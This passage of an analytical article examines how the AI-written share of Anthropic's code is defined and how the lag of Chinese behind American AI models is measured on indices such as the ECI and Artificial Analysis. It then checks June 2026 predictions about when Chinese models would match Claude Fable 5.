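|---|---|---|---|
| All useful code, credited to whoever drafted it | 3,600 | 4,000 | 90% |
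| Merged code, credited to whoever drafted it | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Merged code, credited to whoever wrote the final version | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |

Amodei's forecast would come true for this team on the first count and fail badly on the third.

The share can change even when the definition is fixed. If AI had written 3,000 lines of automated tests instead of throwaway scripts, and the team had merged them, the second figure would have risen from 60% to 90% even though people typed just as many lines. One commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* pointed out that "the denominator isn't fixed", since people produce more of whatever becomes easier to produce. Another said that Claude wrote over 90% of their lines, but that for perhaps 10% it did something interesting on its own that was good enough to use without heavy rewriting.

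### What companies reported in 2026

In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code. The next month Amodei said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that his forecast had come true at Anthropic, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. The spokesperson's range, given four months after the forecast's deadline, included the predicted 90% only as its upper limit.

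Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* finally gave a defined figure, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May 2026. The company calls this figure conservative, because its system misses some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include code that ordinary programs generate automatically. A footnote adds that the company's leaders had put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Because the document contains both figures, headlines about it differed. The Decoder ran *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and The Next Web ran *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

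The newest figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. A false statement in a prospectus is riskier for a company than a careless remark on stage. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the document doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and that nobody outside the company has verified several of its operating figures.

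| Period | AI's share at Anthropic | Share of what | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Not defined | Amodei, quoted by Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research, an estimate |
| January 2026 | 70 to 90% | Not defined | A spokesperson, in Fortune |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production | Anthropic |
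| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions", not defined | The prospectus, in Business Standard |

Other companies have reported similar rises. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, gives Google's share as 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. Google's 75% refers to new code, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 80% of merged lines. Snap reported more than 65% of new code, and Airbnb's chief executive said 60%. The financial company Chime claimed that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months. A jump that fast may partly reflect how the company counts "assisted" code.

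All these numbers come from the companies themselves, several of which sell AI coding tools. The figures are still good evidence that AI's share is large and has grown quickly, since so many firms with different ways of counting report the same trend. They can't show whether a particular firm is above or below 90%, because how a firm defines AI-written code can change its figure by more than the gap in dispute. They are also weak evidence about code worldwide, because companies with low shares have less reason to announce them.

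The figures also don't show that people have nearly stopped writing code. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. By the third quarter, the average volume was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard, and 10% of that would be 4.5 times the 2024 output. These are rough upper limits, because Claude's share may be well above 90% and the remainder includes automatically generated code. The extra code may not all be worth having. In the same month as the 90% figure, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

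### Four verdicts

On the strict reading, which covers all code, the forecast was wrong. In September 2025 the best available figures were between about 20 and 40%. The forecast doesn't seem to have come true since then, because even Google, which is very well placed to adopt these tools, reported 75% in 2026.

On the charitable reading, which covers only Anthropic, the forecast was also wrong at the deadline if only merged lines count. This holds even without Redwood's 50% figure, because Anthropic was still reporting "more than 80%" eight months after the deadline, and it is hard to believe that the share had reached 90% and then fallen while the models improved. If every useful script counts, the verdict is "cannot decide", because nobody published a figure for September 2025 that included them all.

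Amodei was right about the direction, and he deserves more credit for that than an F reflects. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. If Redwood's estimate is roughly right, his 90% was about 40 points too high soon after the deadline, while a forecast of no change would have been more than 45 points too low.

His timing was poor. If "contributions" in the prospectus roughly means merged lines, Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after he spoke. He had allowed at most six. Redwood's range of 9 to 15 months was closer, though possibly a little early too. Because Anthropic's May count has gaps, the real date could be somewhat earlier.

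## Measuring how far one country's models lag another's

Unlike Amodei's forecast about code, which gave a percentage, a forecast that Chinese models will match an American one doesn't specify a unit. People measure the gap between the two countries' models in points, per cent or months, and the same two models can look close in one unit and far apart in another.

### The score gap and the two lags

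A chart of test scores over time could have two rising lines. The upper line would show the best score any American model had reached by each date, and the lower line would show the same for Chinese models.

The score gap is the vertical distance between the American and Chinese lines on a given day. The backward-looking lag is the horizontal distance from today's point on the Chinese line left to the American line, or the time since American models first had the ability that Chinese models have now. The forward-looking lag is the horizontal distance from today's point on the American line right to the Chinese line, or the time until Chinese models match the ability that American models have now.

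Suppose the American line stands at 100 today and gains 2 points a month, while the Chinese line stands at 90 and gains 1. The score gap is 10 points. The American line passed 90 five months ago, so the backward-looking lag is five months. The Chinese line will reach 100 in ten months, so the forward-looking lag is ten months. If the Chinese line gained 4 points a month instead, the forward-looking lag would shrink to two and a half months, but the backward-looking lag would still be five months.

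For a given score gap, the backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader moved, and the forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower will move. The two lags are equal only if those speeds are equal. The independent analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that "the gap" usually means the backward-looking lag, because the forward-looking lag is a forecast and requires assumptions about computing power, talent and much else.

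### How the main measures work

The publisher of a fixed-weight average, such as the Artificial Analysis index, multiplies each benchmark score by its weight and adds up the results. If three tests have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a model scores 60, 80 and 30 on them, its index score is 30 + 24 + 6 = 60. The Artificial Analysis index had nine evaluations in July 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

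scaling01 has two objections to using it as a measure of general ability. Tasks for agents (models that carry out a job in many steps) and short programming problems make up 58% of the weight, and somebody chose that percentage by hand. The index also ignores difficulty, so a point gained on an easy test counts as much as a point gained on a hard one with the same weight. The analyst still thinks that the rankings match users' experience well, and treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

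The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) replaces the chosen weights with *item response theory*, a statistical method from exam research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the paper behind the method. Epoch AI gives the formula, which in words is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

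A hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2. For a model with an ability of 157, the slope times the difference between ability and difficulty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the formula gives an expected score of 60%. For a model with an ability of 162, the product is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, and the expected score is 80%. The slope is realistic. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 has an ability of about 144 and scores 10% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 has an ability of about 150 and scores 27%. These figures imply a slope of roughly 0.22.

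A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. One edition of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. The index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests by having taken both. It can therefore compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one, even though the tests that challenged the first are now too easy to tell the best models apart.

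The numbers on the ECI scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and the scale has no upper limit. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a 10-point rise is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. A specialised model may score low overall even if it excels in its own field.

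Arena uses a statistical model to find the ratings that best explain its users' blind votes. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)), so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. The ECI leaves out such ratings because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. Testers record how long skilled people need for each task, have the model try the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes most one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour ones and few that take a week, its horizon is four hours.

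A difference in time horizons converts easily into a lag, because the best models' horizons have grown by doubling. scaling01 puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months. A follower with a two-hour horizon is two doublings behind a leader with an eight-hour one, so its backward-looking lag is about eight months. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon because this turns steady doubling into a nearly straight line.

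### Two ways to calculate a lag, tried on Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on its own index, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Many people wondered whether China had caught up.

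Models come out weeks or months apart, so the leading country has rarely had one whose score exactly matches that of the follower's model. *Bracketing* deals with this by finding the leader's models that score just below and just above the follower's and measuring how long before it each was released. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 fell between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which were released 1.2 and 1.6 months before it, so the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. The ECI had no official score for Kimi K3 yet, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the available results. That score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

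Bracketing uses only real models and dates, but the result depends on when the leader releases models. If American companies had released nothing between January and June, the bracket would be five months wide, however precise the scores were. The bracket also treats every score as exact, so it isn't an error margin.

The other way is to fit a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. Using this method, scaling01 estimated a lag of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. Trend lines are less sensitive to a single early or late release, and they show whether the lag is growing. But the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. The Artificial Analysis index can't go above 100, so scaling01 fitted an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. The ECI has no ceiling, so a straight line is adequate.

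Fitting one trend line through periods of slower and faster progress also gives a lag that is wrong for both. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A 7-point gap is therefore a lag of 14 months at the slower pace and 6 months at the faster one. The analyst scaling01 acknowledges that their trend lines would overstate the lag if Kimi K3 was the start of a faster Chinese trend.

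In data from 1 September, Epoch AI scored Kimi K3 at 157.3, with a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. That score is nearly 2 points above scaling01's preliminary figure but within its interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Teortaxes, the researcher whose estimate started the June exchange, had correctly guessed 157 to 158.

With Epoch AI's score of 157.3, Kimi K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6). Drawing a straight line between those two models now gives a lag of 4.9 months, down from 5.3 with the preliminary score. Epoch AI's trend line for the best models gives a similar lag, since it passed 157.3 around 10 February, 5.1 months before Kimi K3 came out.

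The uncertainty in the score matters more than these differences. If Kimi K3's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the lag would be about 7.3 months, and if it were at the top, about 3.8 months. This range is rough because the American models' scores are uncertain too. The data doesn't support an estimate of the lag on the day of release much more precise than four to seven months.

### Why the two indices disagreed

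Much of the difference between the estimates of 1.2 to 1.6 months and 4.4 to 5.3 months comes from the mix of benchmarks. Kimi K3 was strongest at the kinds of work that the Artificial Analysis index weights most heavily. It ranked first, ahead of Fable 5, on an Arena leaderboard for building web pages. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis rated it 1543, second only to Fable 5's 1574. But scaling01 reports that on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. The lag was therefore zero in web development and more than seven months in mathematics, so the lag on a combined index depends on how much weight each field gets.

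The difficulty of the tests also affects the measured gap. When both countries' models do well on an easy test, a fixed-weight average counts them as nearly equal for that test's share of the index. The ECI's estimates for the best models depend little on such a test and much more on hard ones, where Kimi K3 was weaker. The benchmarks in scaling01's preliminary calculation included FrontierMath and tests of science, factual recall and chess.

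But part of the disagreement has little to do with Kimi K3's own results. On the Artificial Analysis index it scored slightly above Opus 4.8, and on the ECI it scored 0.4 points below, so the two indices nearly agree about that pair. They disagree about OpenAI's models from the spring. The ECI places GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 above Kimi K3, while on the Artificial Analysis index only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were ahead of it. Choosing which American models to count can therefore change the lag even when the index stays the same, as these brackets from Epoch AI's September data show:

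| American models counted | Just below Kimi K3 | Just above Kimi K3 | Lag on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| All except OpenAI's "Pro" versions | GPT-5.4 (5 March) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 2.8 to 4.4 months |
| Anthropic's only | Opus 4.7 (16 April) | Opus 4.8 (28 May) | 1.6 to 3.0 months |

The "Pro" versions use more computing for each answer, so it is debatable whether to count them. The last row leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners in April. If it counts as released and scaling01's estimate of about 161 for it is right, it becomes the upper neighbour, and the lag behind Anthropic rises to between 3.3 and 5.3 months.

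The ECI figure is the better measure of whether Chinese models had caught up in general, because it covers more kinds of ability and takes difficulty into account. The Artificial Analysis figure is good evidence for a narrower claim, that Kimi K3 was very close to the best American models at agent work and short programming tasks. *On Kimi K3*, an essay on the AI blog thezvi, placed the preliminary ECI score exactly on the existing Chinese trend and expressed doubt that the model was much better in practice than its size would suggest.

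These lag measurements don't include price or speed. Artificial Analysis found that running a task from its index cost $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $1.80 with Opus 4.8. On the longer AA-Briefcase tasks, though, Kimi K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour on average. A buyer might reasonably consider Kimi K3 ahead or behind depending on the task.

### What others have estimated

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese model's ECI score and counted back to the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within 1 point of each other as equal. The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

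Averaging the lag over days gives a higher figure than measuring it on the day a model comes out. The lag is smallest just after a Chinese release, and headlines about it tend to appear that week. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data on 13 August, four weeks after its release, and by then its lag had grown from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.3–6.2 months.

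Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The group notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two figures don't show that China's lag fell from seven months to four, because the rule for catching up had changed too. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model therefore qualified unless it was clearly worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag was six months.

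Over the same five months, the score gap averaged 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, which suggests that the four-month figure is too low. Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers can't see, and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones.

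The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. A separate estimate for this field is useful because a model can lag further in it than on coding benchmarks. According to scaling01, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 in the institute's simulated networks, although it was close to Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks that Zhipu reported itself. When GLM-5.2 came out, Opus 4.5 was almost seven months old and Opus 4.8 was less than a month old.

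Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months. Others report gaps in scores rather than time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence reports a gap of 3% on LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions so that models are less likely to have seen them. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the American lead on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025.

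| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Lag between American and Chinese models on the ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Lag between closed and open-weight models on the ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
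| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3's lag on a preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Lag on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Lag | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, September 2025 | Score gap between the best American model and DeepSeek's on software and cyber tasks | Over 20% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Score gap on LiveBench | 3% |
| Stanford's AI Index, February 2025 | Score gap on Chatbot Arena | 1.70% |

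Most of the lags fall between four and seven months. The outlier, 1.2 to 1.6 months, comes from the index with the narrowest mix of tasks. Three of the estimates use the ECI, so they are not fully independent and the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

Forward-looking lags become measurable once the follower has caught up. Epoch AI's September data lists ten American models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex, that set a new record and that a Chinese model has since equalled. The wait for each was:

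| American model | Released | First Chinese model with at least the same ECI | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
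| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

The average lag is about 6.5 months. This is probably a little low, because it leaves out the American models that no Chinese model had yet equalled. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, had gone unmatched for 5.3 months by 13 August.

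A forward-looking lag can only be estimated until the lagging country matches the leading model. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line to 161 points, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, and got a date of 7 March 2027, 11 months after the model's restricted release. That is much longer than the backward-looking lag of 6.1 months from the same trend lines. One reason is that Mythos Preview was ahead of Epoch AI's trend for the best models, which didn't reach 161 until the middle of May. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's employees already had the model, would add another six weeks.

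### How a 3% gap can mean many months

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap and a lag of several months can both be right, because the lag depends on how fast the leader improved on the same test. If the best American models took five months to gain their most recent 3 points, a follower 3 points behind is five months behind. Points near the top of a test often take a long time to gain because only the hardest questions are left.

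The ECI's formula shows the effect. Kimi K3 and Fable 5 had abilities of about 157 and 162. On the benchmark in the earlier example, which had a difficulty of 155, models with those abilities were expected to score 60% and 80%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 142 and the same slope, they would be expected to score 95% and 98%. The gap in scores shrinks from 20 points to 3, but the gap in ability is still 5 points, which the best models need more than four months to cover at 14 points a year.

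A percentage can be even less informative on a scale with an arbitrary zero. For example, Fable 5's 36-point lead over GLM-5.1 on Chatbot Arena was 2.4% of Fable 5's rating. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, each model would win as many votes as before, but the percentage would fall to 1.4%. The percentages in Stanford's AI Index have this problem, and a win rate would have been clearer. Percentages of ECI scores have it too. Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 on that scale was 5.2 points, or 3% of Fable 5's score.

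A "3%" gap on a test scored out of 100 can mean two things. If the leader scores 80, a follower 3 percentage points behind scores 77, and a follower whose score is 3% lower has 77.6. A checker should record the leader's and the follower's scores instead of the percentage.

### How revisions move the scores

Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, 60 in August and 44 in September. The 16-point fall came from a revision of the index and is not evidence that the model got worse.

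The three-test example from earlier shows how this can happen. The model scored 60, 80 and 30 on tests with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, for a total of 60. Suppose the publisher replaces the second test, which has become too easy, with a harder one on which the same model scores 27. The total falls to 30 + 8.1 + 6, or about 44. Publishers have good reason to replace easy tests, because an index full of them can't separate the best models.

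Comparing scores across versions is therefore as misleading here as it was with DeepSeek R1 and Fable 5. Kimi K3 scored 44 in September, below GLM-5.2's 51 in mid-2026, although it had clearly beaten GLM-5.2 in July. A checker should save a copy of the table on the day. Measuring a lag takes more than two scores from the same version. The publisher must also have rescored the leader's older models on that version, or nobody can tell when the leader first reached the follower's score.

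The ECI changes in smaller steps. Epoch AI recalculates every score when a new result comes in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. In an earlier edition, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Fable 5 scored 161.0. By September, Fable 5 was ahead, 162.5 to 161.7. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 in the data behind the open-weight estimate to 152.6 in September, a difference equal to about two months of progress at the frontier.

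Small shifts like these can still distort a lag if a checker compares scores from different editions. For example, scaling01's preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 falls between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex in Epoch AI's September table, which gives a lag of 5.3 to 7.1 months. Using Kimi K3's September score instead gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

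## Checking the June 2026 predictions against a baseline and the record so far

It takes no skill to predict in June that Beijing will be colder in December, because a simple rule would give the same forecast, called the baseline forecast. An outcome can show whether a forecaster knew more than the rule only when their forecast differs from the baseline, since the outcome then counts in favour of one and against the other.

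### A baseline from past lags

For the June question, the simplest rule is that Chinese models will match Fable 5 after the usual lag. Adding the shortest, average and longest lags in Epoch AI's record from 2023 to late 2025 to the two possible starting dates gives:

| Counted from | Shortest lag (4 months) | Average lag (7 months) | Longest lag (14 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's public release, 9 June 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 9 January 2027 | 9 August 2027 |
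| Mythos Preview's restricted release, 7 April 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 7 November 2026 | 7 June 2027 |

Whether Musk's or Tang's prediction matches the baseline depends on the starting date. The average lag ends in the quarter Musk predicted if it is counted from June, but before that quarter, as Tang predicted, if it is counted from April. June is the better choice because the claim is about Fable 5 and Epoch AI dates models by their release. Chinese developers who wanted to learn from the model's answers also had no ordinary way to query it before June.

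The seven-month figure averages backward-looking lags, so using it as a forecast assumes that Chinese models improve as fast as American ones. Using the actual waits for a Chinese model to match an American record-holder avoids that assumption. Two of the ten waits in Epoch AI's September data ended only in July, when Kimi K3 came out, so a June baseline can't include them.

The other eight lasted between 3.8 and 9.4 months. If the wait for Fable 5 matched one of these, it would end by 31 December 2026 in four cases and in the first quarter of 2027 in the other four, so the baseline is about 50% by the end of 2026.

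By the end of March the estimate would be 100%, which is too high because GPT-4 went unmatched for 14 months, and in June several of the newer American models still had no Chinese equal. About 90% seems fairer, though that is also rough because only five Chinese models ended the eight waits.

Tang's forecast is furthest from these figures. He implied a 93 to 100% chance of something the baseline puts at 50%, so he had much more to gain or lose than Musk. If "Probably Q1" meant 75% by the end of March, Musk was a little less confident than the baseline, and a match in February would not be evidence of special insight. If he meant 75% for that quarter alone, he was bolder than the baseline, which gives that quarter only about 40%.

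Teortaxes' seven-month lag is the baseline itself, counted from an earlier start.

Tang had some reason to expect a shorter wait. According to Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, GLM-5.2 had just undermined a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Counted from 9 June, that lag would end between 9 October and 9 January, and most of that range falls before the new year.

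### What a trend line predicted

A trend line reflects how far a new model is ahead of its predecessors, which past lags do not. scaling01's trend line therefore gives a later date than past lags do for matching Mythos Preview's estimated 161 points on the ECI: 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Taken literally, the band leaves about a 5% chance of a match before 28 December, so Tang's forecast looks very unlikely and Musk's looks ordinary.

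But scaling01 also fitted a line to each of the leading Chinese companies and got quite different results. Moonshot's line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from 7 November to 22 February 2027. Zhipu's reaches it on 31 December, with a 90% range from 24 October to 21 April 2027. Based on these lines, Tang had roughly even odds of being right.

The three central dates can't all be right, because China as a whole reaches 161 as soon as its first company does. The company lines may be too steep, because they belong to the two fastest-rising Chinese developers, and a company that has had a lucky run often slows down. The national line may be too shallow if those companies really have sped up.

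The bands are also too narrow to use as odds. They fix Mythos Preview's score at 161, although its 90% interval runs from 158 to 166. If the target were 166, Moonshot's line, which rises by 13.8 points a year, would take more than four months longer to reach it. The bands also describe a smooth line, but a company has to release an actual model, which may come out months after the line crosses the target.

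For Fable 5, which had a score of 160 at the time, the dates would be some weeks earlier. Past lags and trend lines together suggest a match between late December and early March. Musk's prediction is close to this, so he would need to be right about something more specific to earn much credit.

### Chinese releases from July to November

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, four weeks after the exchange, and Artificial Analysis put it 3 points behind Fable 5. It led Fable 5 on Code Arena's front-end table, with 1,679 points to 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. That 48-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes between the two. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some American models came close to 90%.

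Zhipu followed in August with GLM-5.3, which was better at coding and agent work than GLM-5.2. By then American companies had also released new models. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* put the model fourth on version 4.3.2 of the index, with 55 points. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model had overtaken OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

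Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46 points. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. The change in tests widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points to 12. Version 5 gives more weight to science, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was weak. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

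Other Chinese models scored much lower. GLM-5.3 and the October edition of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 32 on version 5, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Alibaba released Qwen 4 as a closed model, and users seem to have liked it less than its predecessors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Chips and distillation

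Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals after a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases because it had less access to chips. GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and Moonshot could take a year or more between releases instead of six months, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

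Distillation became harder too. On 8 September the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" campaigns. The Chinese government rejected this and said that many AI companies use distillation. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and American companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material.

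Tom's Hardware estimates that these obstacles could lengthen the lag to nine months, from between three and six. The estimate is speculative, since nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they relied on rented chips or distillation. A nine-month wait from 9 June would end on 9 March 2027, still within Musk's quarter. Tang has less room for delay. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is already out, so chip rules can't delay it, and much of the June dispute now depends on how good it is.

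### Fixed and moving targets

In late November Tom's Hardware compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by then scored 47 points, with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. Both scores come from the same version of the index, and the comparison fairly measures how far China is behind the frontier. But it is the wrong comparison for checking the June predictions, because the X user had asked about Fable as it was in June, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* dates that model's release to November, five months after the exchange.

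A prediction can become almost impossible to fulfil if its target moves, because a developer that improves only as fast as the leader never catches up. A checker who replaced Fable 5 with 5.1 and then with 5.2 would mark Musk and Tang wrong as long as Anthropic kept improving its models. The separate claim that Chinese models have reached the frontier is clearly "not met".

The opposite mistake was common in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* argued that Kimi K3 had caught up with models that "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago". That was partly true of those particular models, but the headline implied that China had caught up with the U.S. frontier, which keeps moving. The same article noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer systems, which could restore some of the U.S. lead.

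The index has to stay fixed as well as the model. Kimi K3 scored 60 points in August, equal to Fable 5's July score, but GLM-5.2's score had also risen over the summer. This suggests that the index had changed and that Kimi K3 hadn't suddenly caught up.

Checking Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore requires Fable 5's score on a version of the Artificial Analysis index that includes both models. Version 5 may not include both. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race, stopped using the index in November because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. If version 5 lacks either score, a checker has to use version 4.3.2.

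On that version, the ranking helps even without Fable 5's exact score. Only three models ranked above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra, a flagship that OpenAI was still building in July, ranked below it. If Fable 5 had outscored Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have to be one of those three, and it would also have beaten GPT-6 Astra. That is unlikely, although the ranking might leave out superseded models. Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably matched Fable 5.

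The result might be different with other tests. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions in version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37% and Fable 5.1 scores 60%. Fable 5 might well be ahead on the new version if Artificial Analysis scored it.

### The verdicts on 4 December 2026

These are the verdicts on the versions of the claim set out earlier, with a deadline of 31 March 2027:

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
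|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model ranks first on Code Arena | Met in July 2026 | Kimi K3 had 1,679 points, Fable 5 had 1,631 |
| It equals Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index | Probably met in October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on version 4.3.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra |
| It reaches the bottom of Fable 5's error interval on the ECI | Open | Kimi K3 was too low, and Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have no score yet |
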